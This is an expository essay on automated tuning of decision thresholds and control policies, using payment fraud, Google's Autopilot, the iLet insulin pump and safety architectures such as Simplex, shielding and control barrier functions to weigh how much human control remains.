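# Automated tuning of thresholds and policies, and what human control remains

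## What a self-adjusting threshold is and what the human configurer used to do

A threshold is the value at which a system changes what it does, such as the fraud score above which a bank refuses a payment. It is the simplest case of a policy, the full rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A person, called the configurer, used to choose these values by hand and revise them from time to time. In a self-adjusting system, software called the tuner uses data to change the threshold or policy, in some systems every few minutes.

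When an $80 card payment fails at an online shop, the shopper sees little more than a refusal. According to *Card declines*, a help page from the payments company Stripe, the card issuer's automated systems and models decide whether to authorise a charge, and issuers label most refusals "generic", which leaves the reason unclear. The shop may also screen payments itself. Stripe's fraud product, Radar, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99, and Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* puts the default threshold for blocking at 75. Somebody at Stripe picked that number, and a merchant could keep it or change it. According to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, merchants who adopt the newer risk settings permanently give up that default rule, and the software manages their blocking threshold for them. No person picks the resulting threshold, although several people make decisions that lead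 to it.

### Four levels of setting

Those choices sit at different levels. The lowest is a single decision, such as declining an $80 payment. The next is the threshold or policy, for instance "decline at a fraud probability of 5% or more". Above that is the tuning rule, the procedure that changes the threshold, such as "every night, recompute the cut-off from the last ninety days of payments". The top level contains the objective, which is the quantity the tuner is meant to raise or lower, and any limits on the tuner's outputs. A card issuer's objective could be fraud losses plus the cost of wrong declines, and its limit could be that the cut-off never drops below 2%. Fixed limits of this kind, set outside the tuner, form a constraint envelope.

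Estimating the probability of fraud and deciding whether to act on it are separate steps, but they are easy to confuse because a fraud model's output looks like a verdict. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to a popular machine-learning library, compares them to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The library uses a cut-off of 0.5 unless the user sets another or has the software search for the one that maximises a chosen metric. In an insurance example, the search selects a cut-off of about 0.02. This leaves the model and its probability estimates unchanged, and the only new human input is the metric.

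Under manual configuration, a person sets the threshold directly. At the payment processor Worldline, each transaction's score is the percentage probability of fraud, and the merchant enters the score at which the system refuses a transaction. Adyen's *How do I adjust my fraud risk blocking threshold?* describes a similar choice at another processor, where merchants can also write blocking rules based on their own "domain expertise".

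Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a vertical autoscaler that works out how much processor time and memory a program needs. One field in a configuration file determines whether the autoscaler only recommends an allocation or also applies it. According to Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, in "Off" mode the autoscaler only stores its recommendations, and an engineer may apply them or not. In "Recreate" mode, it shuts the program down and restarts it with the new allocation when the current one differs enough from the recommendation. In both modes, an engineer can set a minimum and a maximum for the recommendations.

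| Level | Manual configuration | Recommended settings with human approval | Full self-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | System, with a person for some cases | System, with a person for some cases | System, with a person for some cases |
| Threshold or policy | Configurer | Tuner proposes, configurer accepts or refuses | Tuner |
| Tuning rule | The configurer's own habits | Engineers, often at a vendor | Engineers, often at a vendor |
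| Objective and limits | Configurer, often without writing them down | People | People |

The organisation affected by a self-adjusting threshold often doesn't control the rule that tunes it. A merchant on Radar picks one of three risk settings: maximise protection, balance risk and revenue, or maximise revenue. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* shows that this choice moves the blocking thresholds, while Stripe's models determine their values. The merchant therefore chooses a rough objective, but Stripe controls the tuning rule. Merchants can also enter their own threshold for one of the controls and test it against past payments, and the account then displays the label "Manual mode". Choosing among three presets gives a merchant only a little meta-level oversight, which is human control over how a system changes its settings, as opposed to control over the settings themselves.

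A person can also stay involved by reviewing individual decisions. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) describes a system, typical of recent designs, that sorts payments into approve, review and decline. It uses two cut-offs, which an institution can fix or let the system adjust for uncertainty in the data. An optimiser can even set the width of the review band. In Muric and Minton's *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), people supply a target and a review budget, and the software returns the pair of thresholds that performs best within that budget, on the generous assumption that human reviewers never make mistakes.

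Human review is too expensive for some payments, though. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studied AI agents that buy online services without asking anyone to confirm each purchase. The median payment was $0.007, and one human review cost 143 times that amount. At that ratio, a person can sensibly inspect the agent's instructions and tools before it spends anything, or set the share of honest traffic that the system may flag, but can't sensibly review each payment. The paper also shows that controlling each threshold may not be enough to control the policy. Seven detectors, each fitted to flag 10% of traffic, together sent 47% to review.

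### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose a model gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a wrong decline, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed fraud. Correct decisions cost nothing. Declining is a mistake only if the payment was genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Approving is a mistake only if the payment was fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Declining is the cheaper choice when

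(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form, which also includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the short form above to sort alerts about possible cyberattacks.

If a wrong decline costs $5 and a missed fraud costs $95, the threshold is a fraud probability of 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. An issuer that follows it will refuse a payment that has a 94% chance of being genuine. Elkan pointed out that refusing a large card transaction can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate.

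A tuner can estimate the costs as well as the probabilities. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) addresses this problem, which arises in many applications where software has to learn both from data. Suppose the tuner infers the cost of a wrong decline from what refused customers do next, and more and more of them pay with another card and never complain. The estimate of C_FP falls from $5 to $1. The threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 95), about 1.04%, although nobody has changed the formula or edited a rule. The system then starts to refuse every payment with a fraud probability between 1.04% and 5%.

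Suppose 800 payments a day fall in that band, with an average fraud probability of 2%. Refusing them stops 16 frauds, which saves $1,520, but turns away 784 genuine customers. At the tuner's figure of $1 each, those customers cost $784, so the day's accounts show a gain of $736. If the true cost is still $5 each, they cost $3,920 and the change loses $2,400 a day. An employee who watches only the tuner's measure of success would see it improve and have no reason to step in.

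Actual costs also vary with the payment, so the threshold becomes a curve. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraud is worth $20, refusing a genuine customer costs $20, approving a fraud loses the full amount and approving a genuine payment earns 2% of it. The threshold is then about 15% for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 one. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) derives a similar curve for a production system at Amazon, where the alternative to passing an order is to investigate it. The inputs are the order's value, the profit margin, the loss from a missed fraud, the cost of an investigation and the cost of "friction" with a wrongly suspected customer. If investigations are free, the expression reduces to the short formula, with C_FP equal to the margin on the order plus the friction cost.

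This mathematics does not supply the costs, so a person has to choose them. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and of a missed fraud at 50, picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on one set of data, and then freezes it. The paper states that the two numbers are an experimental assumption, not an estimate of what banks really lose.

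### The tuning loop

SecureBank's threshold stays fixed once it has been calculated, whereas a tuner repeats the calculation. The tuner observes recent cases and their outcomes, estimates the quantities that the policy depends on, and updates the policy. The system then acts on new cases, and the tuner starts the next round by observing the results. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), an influential IBM article on self-managing computers, describes nearly the same cycle, with the steps monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

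In FraudFox, the loop adjusts the weights used to combine the outputs of several risk-scoring models. When investigators or customers establish that an order was fraudulent (1) or honest (0), the software compares that outcome with the probability it had predicted and shifts the weights in proportion to the difference. The shift is larger when the current weights are more uncertain. Orders close to the cut-off can count for more, because fraudsters who probe a system tend to place orders that score just below it. Butler and colleagues stress that the updating happens "without human intervention".

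A self-adjusting threshold differs in two ways from one that a person sets by doing the same calculations by hand. It changes faster, since a tuner that updates every five minutes goes through 8,640 settings in a thirty-day month. The system's own actions also shape the data for the next update, because a payment that the bank refused can never turn into a disputed charge.

### What configurers contributed besides numbers

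Many old thresholds were defaults that nobody revisited, not values that an expert had carefully chosen. Kephart and Chess observed that large database systems could have hundreds of tunable parameters and that few people knew how to set them. Stripe promotes a Radar feature that tightens blocking during a wave of fraud and relaxes it afterwards. It says merchants no longer need to spot fraud patterns by hand, write emergency rules, or remember to put the settings back. The last item suggests that people often forgot. An automated tuner is probably better than a person at the arithmetic and the constant monitoring.

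Configurers also knew about upcoming events. A shop manager who has planned a sale for Friday can expect a burst of large orders from new customers and loosen the settings on Thursday, but a model trained on ordinary weeks may flag the same burst as an attack. Stripe acknowledges that a merchant may know something about a payment from dealing with the customer, and lets merchants add people whom Radar has wrongly blocked to an allow list. FraudFox lets staff use knowledge that isn't in the transaction history, such as a plan to add investigators next month. It computes in advance a set of options that trade the number of investigations against the fraud caught per investigation, and staff choose among them.

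The threshold also depends on whose costs the formula counts. Five dollars may be a fair estimate of what a wrong decline costs the bank, which loses a fee and some goodwill, but it is far too low for a traveller with one card and an empty fuel tank. The formula works equally well with either party's figure. New York's financial regulator faced a similar problem when it wrote its 2016 rule on software that monitors for money laundering. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the draft would have barred banks from changing their monitoring programmes to reduce suspicious-activity reports because of alert volume or limited resources. The final version gave them some flexibility. A false alarm takes up the bank's staff time, while a missed report mostly harms other people. A tuner set to minimise the bank's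 review costs would therefore make the kind of change that the draft prohibited, even if no one at the bank intended to evade a duty.

The same rule requires that each year either every director sign a board resolution or a senior officer certify that the institution complies. For the software that screens against sanctions lists, the institution must also keep analysing whether its threshold settings still match its risks, and must document the intent behind the design, according to Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation "Clarifying" Transaction Monitoring* (2016). *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from FFIEC, the council that coordinates federal bank examiners, directs them to check that the filtering criteria are reasonable, that someone independent has validated the method and that changes to its assumptions get enough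 oversight. These duties do not rule out automated tuning, but they presuppose a person who can explain why the settings are what they are. The payment firm Stripe likewise holds merchants "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, even when its software sets their thresholds.

### Four views of the human role

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what it does to human control. Four views are common.

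- Machines should do the tuning and people should set the goals, because control over the goals is the control that matters.
- Machines may tune, but only inside fixed limits that people set and the tuner cannot move.
- A person should approve every material change before it takes effect, because nobody can answer for a setting that nobody chose.
- Once machines do the tuning, human control becomes nominal, because the people who nominally hold the goals and the limits can no longer foresee or check what follows from them.

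Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer. Does the choice of an objective determine the policy, or does it still allow results that the person who chose it would have rejected? Can a system that learns from the outcomes of its own decisions detect its mistakes, and can an alarm that keeps recomputing what is normal detect a failure that builds slowly? A limit that is prudent for one firm may do damage when hundreds of firms tighten theirs on the same afternoon. Can people who have stopped setting the values take over when the tuner fails, and can anyone establish months later which threshold applied to the $80 payment and why? If AI agents rewrite their own instructions, what, if anything, stays fixed and under a person's control?

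## The case for letting machines tune while people set the goals

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complicated for even skilled staff to install, configure and tune. It proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess set out the programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Administrators would say what they wanted from a system, and the system would find its own settings.

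Supporters of automated tuning think it increases human control. An administrator cares about parameters such as the size of a memory buffer only because they affect how fast, cheap and reliable the system is. She can change any of them, but she can rarely predict the result because they affect one another. If software tunes the parameters, she can spend her time on questions such as how much reliability is worth paying for. *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005), a set of conference slides from IBM Research, predicted that machines would free administrators to manage systems "at a higher level".

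Kephart and Chess expected the change to be gradual. Software would first gather information for administrators, later recommend actions, and take over low-level decisions as people came to trust it. They warned that automation would prevent many everyday errors but magnify any mistake in the goals. Such a mistake would be hard to trace because goals affect settings only indirectly. Even "maximize utility" would require somebody to spell out how to trade one aim against another. Kephart and Chess therefore wanted simpler ways to express goals, and systems that behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

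Pricing and advertising software more sharply raises the question of whether a stated goal is enough to determine what a system does. A more basic test of automated tuning is whether people get more of what they want once software takes over the settings.

### Google's Autopilot

Google ran a large test of this kind on its own computers. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets memory and processor limits for the company's internal programs, called jobs. A job usually runs as many identical copies, called tasks, on different machines. A task that needs more processor time than its limit may slow down, and one that needs more memory may crash. Engineers who set these limits by hand asked for more than they needed, because a crash hurt them more than idle memory did. Google charged teams for whatever they reserved, but this did little to reduce the excess.

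Slack is the part of the limit that a job doesn't use:

slack = (limit − usage) / limit.

A job with a limit of 10 GB that uses 6 GB has 40% slack. Autopilot's task is to reduce slack without causing more crashes, and it calculates each limit from what the job has used before. The simpler of its two methods records each task's peak memory use in every five-minute period and gives older records less weight:

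weight = 2^(−age / 48 hours).

A reading from two days ago counts half as much as a new one, and one from four days ago counts a quarter as much. For most large jobs, the software picks a level that covers 98% of this weighted history, with periods of heavy use counting for more. Small jobs have fewer spare copies to take over after a crash, so the software uses their highest recent peak. It then adds a safety margin of 10–15% and applies the highest value from the past hour, which makes limits rise quickly and fall slowly. A small job with a recent peak of 8 GB would get a limit of about 9 GB.

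The second method replaces these fixed choices with many small models, each of which calculates limits using its own safety margin and its own rate of discounting old data. The software penalises each model according to how often the job would have exceeded the limit, how often it would have left memory idle, and how often the limit would have changed. It then uses the model with the lowest total penalty for that job.

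Google's engineers choose the weights on these penalties, which roughly stand for the money lost through poor service and the money spent on machines. To set them, the engineers simulated Autopilot on past records and looked at the jobs it served worst. Where they found the result unacceptable, they gave those jobs more influence and ran the simulation again. So people set the goal partly by seeing what the tuner did with it, which takes more work than just writing down an objective.

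The results below are for four groups of 5,000 jobs each. Under a hard limit, the system kills a task as soon as it uses too much memory. Under a soft limit, it kills the task only if the whole machine is running short of memory. A job counts as badly hit on a day when its memory failures exceed five or a seventh of its tasks, whichever is larger.

| How the memory limit is set | Average slack | Memory failures per task per day | Job-days badly hit in a month |
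|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, weighted history | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, lowest cost | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

In the paper, jobs using Autopilot's cost-based method had 23% slack, compared with 46% for jobs with manual soft limits, and one-tenth as many were badly hit by memory failures. Individual failures fell by only about a third, because the method allows an occasional crash when other tasks can take over the work.

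The comparison of the four groups was observational. Rzadca and colleagues couldn't randomly assign large production jobs to Autopilot because moving one required its owner's consent. Jobs with erratic memory use may have stayed under manual control because Autopilot handled them badly, which would make the engineers look worse than they were. Google had also moved small jobs to Autopilot automatically, so job sizes differed between the groups.

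To reduce this problem, the researchers followed 500 jobs that switched in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and the number of job-days with any memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Comparing the same jobs before and after removes most of the concern about selection. The sample still includes only jobs that switched successfully, although the researchers say that most did. Nearly all of these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits when they switched, which could prevent some crashes by itself. The change in limits probably doesn't explain the whole fall in slack, since manual jobs with soft limits still averaged 46%.

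The engineers in this comparison changed limits only 334 times in a month across 10,000 manually managed jobs, while Autopilot made changes a few hundred times more often per job. An attentive engineer would surely do better than 46% slack. But Rzadca and colleagues estimate that one manual change takes half an hour, so changing each of the 10,000 jobs once would take 5,000 hours, or about thirty engineers working full time for a month. That much engineering time would have been too expensive for Google, which is a large part of the case for automated tuning.

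Some evidence suggests that people's attention did move elsewhere. One team had been making about eight manual changes a month before it switched to Autopilot. Another team's on-duty engineers went from three emergency calls a week to less than one. The tuner also created some new work. One group blamed Autopilot for a series of crashes and only found the bug in its own code a few weeks later. Some engineers wanted to do more than state goals. Google let teams supply their own formulas for calculating limits, so they no longer set the limits themselves but still controlled how they were calculated. Within three months, those formulas were managing 13% of the company's computing resources.

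Autopilot's problem is easier than many in automated tuning. Once it has measured a job's memory use, the software can calculate how almost any other limit would have performed. A bank, by contrast, can't observe how the payments it declines would have turned out. The figures are also from 2020 and describe one company's workload, but by then the weighted-history method had already inspired the Kubernetes autoscaler described earlier.

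### An insulin pump with almost nothing to set

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in medicine. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in glucose that in severe cases leaves a person confused or unconscious. Patients and clinicians usually configure an insulin pump together, choosing the background rate of insulin, the dose for each gram of carbohydrate, and the amount needed to bring down a high reading.

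The iLet, a pump made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight to start. It reads glucose from a sensor under the skin and adjusts delivery every five minutes. At mealtimes, the user tells the device whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates. Neither the user nor a clinician can change a dose. They can only move the glucose target from its normal 120 mg/dL to 110 or 130, for all or part of the day.

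*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reported a test of the iLet at 16 American centres. The researchers followed 326 people aged 6 to 79 for 13 weeks, with 219 randomly assigned to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over roughly the past three months. The usual goal in the United States is below 7%, which only about a fifth of patients there meet.

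| Outcome | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin, start and 13 weeks | 7.9%, 7.3% | 7.7%, 7.7% |
| Time with glucose in the target range, start and during the trial | 51%, 65% | 51%, 54% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, events per 100 participant-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Unscheduled visits | 64 | 12 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, glycated haemoglobin was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). iLet users also spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range. Those who started with the worst glucose control improved the most, and results within the iLet group became more alike. This pattern is consistent with some patients having begun with poor settings, but better automatic dosing could also produce it.

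The safety results are less clear. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia was higher in the iLet group, with 10 events compared with 3 in the other group, but a difference that size could easily be chance (P = 0.39). The trial was also too small to rule out a real increase. Participants in both groups spent about the same amount of time with very low glucose.

There were about 29 unscheduled visits per 100 people with the iLet and 11 per 100 with usual care. Part of the gap comes from the trial's design, since people in usual care took questions to their own doctors. Nineteen people in the iLet group (9%) stopped using the device before the trial ended. Beta Bionics supplied the pumps and helped fund the trial, and two of the authors were its employees and shareholders. The main funder, however, was a public research institute.

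### Removing the settings or automating the doses

For most participants, the iLet introduced automatic insulin adjustments every few minutes at the same time as it removed the settings. Only 31% had previously used a hybrid closed-loop system, a pump that adjusts background insulin automatically but still relies on the user at mealtimes. Most of the others had used injections or pumps without automation. When Russell and colleagues excluded previous hybrid users, the difference in glycated haemoglobin grew from 0.5 to 0.6 points. Automatic dosing therefore probably accounts for some of the benefit, but we can't tell from the trial how much.

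A cleaner trial would give two groups the same automatic dosing, with clinicians choosing the parameters in one and software choosing them in the other. A short phase at the end of the iLet trial came a little closer to this design. According to Stanford Health Care's *The Insulin-Only Bionic Pancreas Pivotal Trial*, the researchers randomly assigned people leaving the device to resume their usual treatment with either iLet-guided doses or their old regimen. The phase lasted two to four days, which is much too short to affect glycated haemoglobin.

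Tandem's automated pump system, Control-IQ, allows an indirect comparison with the iLet. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025) note in *Closed-loop therapy* that patients and clinicians program its background rates and that it has no adaptive learning. In earlier trials, Control-IQ raised time in the target range by 11 percentage points, the same gain as the iLet. It lowered glycated haemoglobin by less, 0.3 points in adults and adolescents, even though nobody in its comparison group had an automated pump. Royston and colleagues warn against comparing systems across trials, because participants and conditions differ. Still, a pump with human-chosen settings can evidently deliver much of the improvement.

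One comparison favours the pump that relies on human settings. In a study of 202 young people who rarely gave themselves mealtime insulin, Control-IQ users spent 55% of the time in range, compared with 47% for users of Omnipod 5, which calculates its own background rate. Close Concerns' *Diabetes Care publishes study assessing glycemic outcomes with Control-IQ and Omnipod 5* (2025) attributes the gap to Control-IQ users spending more time in automated mode and to the pump's automatic correction doses, which Omnipod 5 lacks. The young people were not randomly assigned to a pump, so other differences may also have contributed. For these patients, what the pump did between meals probably mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm had chosen its settings.

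Research on type 2 diabetes supports the same conclusion. According to Close Concerns' *Meta-analysis of AID use in T2D shows significant glycemic benefits*, time in range improved by 7 to 20 percentage points across three systems, and the benefit seems to come mainly from automated delivery rather than any device's particular features.

People who favour self-tuning can make their case if the iLet does about as well as a well-programmed pump, because it spares patients and clinicians the considerable work of carbohydrate counting and expert programming. AJMC's *Bionic Pancreas More Effective at Managing T1D Compared With Standard Insulin Delivery* quotes the director of the institute that mainly funded the trial, who said such devices let people worry less about glucose and focus on living. But the trial's main results measure glucose, so they leave that claim largely untested.

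### Evidence since the trial

Much of the later evidence on the iLet comes from the same research group or from the manufacturer. In *The Insulin-Only Bionic Pancreas Pivotal Trial Extension Study*, Lynch, Kanapka and colleagues (2022) followed 90 people from the usual-care group after they switched to the device. Their glycated haemoglobin fell from 7.7% to 7.1% in 13 weeks. This closely matches the original result, but the extension had no comparison group.

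*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas in Patients With Type 1* (Kumar, Aakash and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of randomised studies, confirms the improvement, but the four studies in its table are all reports from the original trial. Two of them cover the 107 adults and 112 young people who made up the 219 iLet users, and a third covers the same adults again, so the pooled result looks more certain than it should. The meta-analysis also puts the odds of an adverse event about 15 times higher with the iLet, but the trial counted failures of the tube that delivers insulin as adverse events only in the iLet group.

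Healio (2025) reported on a study in which patients did about equally well whether a specialist diabetes team or a primary-care team managed the iLet, and whether they received care in person or remotely. The primary-care team had never managed the device before. One of the researchers concluded that the system's automation and simplicity, not the practitioner's experience, were probably responsible for the results. This is the best evidence that the device can work without an expert to configure it, though the study compared ways of supporting the iLet and did not compare the iLet with an adjustable pump.

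*Two Year Real World Data*, from the manufacturer Beta Bionics, reports the largest gain, 1.6 percentage points among people who switched. The starting value comes from a blood test, but the later one is an estimate from glucose sensors. There is also no comparison group, and people often change treatment when their glucose control is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway. The company's dashboard, *Real-World Data*, includes anyone with a starting blood test and at least two weeks of uploaded readings. That sample is broad but can miss people who gave up within days.

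This sort of improvement can occur without removing every setting. HCPLive (2026) reported that glycated haemoglobin fell from 8.46% to 7.76% in 52 patients who started on the MiniMed 780G, an automated pump that keeps several adjustable settings, though there was no control group.

### Objections to having nothing to adjust

A clinician can adjust very little on the iLet when a patient does badly on it. In the trial, two children had long periods of high glucose although the device was already giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed. Their clinicians had to override it from outside the pump, by prescribing additional injections of long-acting insulin. Defenders can reply that this happened to only two children out of 112, and that most patients did better without anyone adjusting doses. That is a good argument for making self-tuning the default, but it does little to help a patient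 who needs an exception.

Users also have information that the pump lacks. Someone who plans to go running in an hour may want less insulin now. According to a July 2026 comparison of pumps by ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, Control-IQ has an exercise mode that raises the target range to 140–160 mg/dL. Omnipod 5 has one that raises the target to 150 and roughly halves doses. An iLet user can pause insulin or choose the 130 target. The device will respond within minutes when glucose starts to fall, but insulin already in the body keeps working, so a quick response can't fully replace advance notice.

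Another worry is that people will find ways around a device they can't adjust. ADCES warns iLet users not to bring down high glucose by announcing meals they haven't eaten, because this disrupts the device's adaptation and makes hypoglycaemia more likely. The problem also arises with pumps that have adjustable settings. In the same guide, ADCES tells MiniMed users not to enter "fake carbs" to get more insulin, and advises users of several other pumps not to change the recommended dose except in unusual cases.

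Adjustable settings are only useful if somebody knows how to adjust them. *Hybrid closed‐loop systems in UK type 1 diabetes care* surveyed 637 health professionals about their confidence in advising patients on different systems. For CamAPS FX, which runs on a phone and works with more than one pump, 22% were not at all confident with one pump and 42% with another. Confidence was higher for the other systems. Some of the professionals who lacked confidence may never have encountered CamAPS FX, but patients who depend on them would gain little from its extra options.

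The iLet also lacks a manual mode. If the sensor fails, the user can enter finger-prick readings, and the pump will use these to set doses for up to 72 hours. After that, it delivers no insulin until the sensor works again, whereas several other pumps fall back on programmed background rates. The iLet displays its recent doses, which can help a user plan injections, but ADCES says a backup plan is vital. People who have never set their own doses may not be able to manage injections well, which is part of the wider problem of lost manual skill.

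Users may also have little choice of goal. The view under discussion leaves goals to people and settings to machines, but an iLet user can choose among only three targets, and engineers at the manufacturer decided everything else. Self-tuning doesn't require so narrow a choice, since CamAPS FX also calculates and updates its own parameters but lets users choose any target from 80 to 200 mg/dL.

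## The case for self-tuning inside fixed limits

The iLet adjusts its own insulin doses, but only up to a maximum. Supporters of self-tuning inside fixed limits care more about the limits than about who chooses the settings inside them. They would let a learned controller change its behaviour any number of times, as long as a simpler layer that the controller can't alter blocks unsafe actions.

The main argument for self-tuning inside fixed limits is that limits are easier to check than policies. Engineers can't examine every policy a tuner might produce, but they may be able to examine a short list of limits once. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button to get more morphine. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, yet the system has to be safe whatever the patient does.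 Financial regulators apply a similar idea when they set a minimum for the collateral that clearing houses demand.

### Simplex: a trusted backup takes over

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that turned down an improvement its researchers had demonstrated on a pilot line, after the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production completely. Running three copies of the program and following the majority wouldn't have helped. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the old copy even when the new version has a bug.

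Simplex pairs two different controllers instead. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses between them using a set of "recoverable" states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but its state is no longer recoverable. At each step:

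1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module checks that the system is inside the recoverable set with room to spare. The margin covers how far the system could move before the next check.
3. If the check succeeds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.
4. Once the system is safe and stable, the module can hand control back, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

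The module rejects a command that might lead to instability and otherwise, in Sha's words, gives it "the benefit of doubt", so it doesn't have to check whether the action is a good one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise, which limits what the normal controller may do.

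Engineers still have to show that faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the backup, and that the backup will always run in time. Verifying the backup can also be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In their case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

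### Shielding: software works out which actions are safe

A shield lets a learned controller choose its actions but removes or replaces unsafe ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate a shield automatically from a specification, written in formal logic, of what must never happen and a coarse model, called an abstraction, of how the environment can respond to each action.

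The software treats these as a game in which the environment makes a move, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The software finds every position from which the system can keep avoiding unsafe states indefinitely. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system in those positions, whatever the environment does next.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank as an example. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres before the valve can close. A person writing a rule by hand might instead forbid opening it at 99 litres.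 The game for this small tank has 602 states, and the software produced the shield in less than a second.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With replacement, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. If a manager removed it after years without an accident, accidents could start, because the shield may have been what prevented them.

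In simulated driving, the shielded learner never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Across the simulations, which also included an Atari game and the water tank, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. This suggests that safety limits don't always make a learner worse.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the system wins the game by definition. A burst pipe that delivers 5 litres a second could therefore flood the tank even though the shield works as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

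### Control barrier functions: the smallest correction

Control barrier functions suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or distance. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, applies them to walking robots and car safety systems. The engineer defines a safety margin, h, which is positive inside the limit and zero at it. Each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − g) × h(current state),

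where g is greater than 0 and no more than 1. The filter then picks the action closest to the controller's proposal that meets this condition. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the guarantee by applying the inequality repeatedly. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − g)^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

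Suppose a server room is at 26°C and its limit is 27°C. The margin is 27 − 26 = 1. With g = 0.5, the room may use up at most half of its margin in one step, so the next temperature can't exceed 26.5°C. The engineers' model of the room is

next temperature = current temperature + 2 − 0.02u,

where u is the amount of cooling. The learned controller proposes u = 60, which gives a predicted temperature of 26 + 2 − 1.2 = 26.8°C. That is below the limit but uses up too much of the margin. The filter raises u to 75, the smallest value that satisfies the condition, and the prediction becomes 26.5°C.

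The value of g determines how early the filter intervenes. With g = 1, it would have accepted 60, because the room would still have been below 27°C, while with g = 0.25 it would have required 87.5. A parameter like this is one more setting that somebody has to choose, but Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, present having a single one as an advantage for industry, where users want a filter that is easy to tune.

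Now suppose the servers add 3 degrees per step, not 2. With u = 75, the temperature reaches 26 + 3 − 1.5 = 27.5°C and exceeds the limit. If nobody corrects the model and the controller keeps requesting too little cooling, the room warms further and levels off at 29°C. The filter's arithmetic is correct and every prediction satisfies the condition, but the guarantee fails because the model is wrong.

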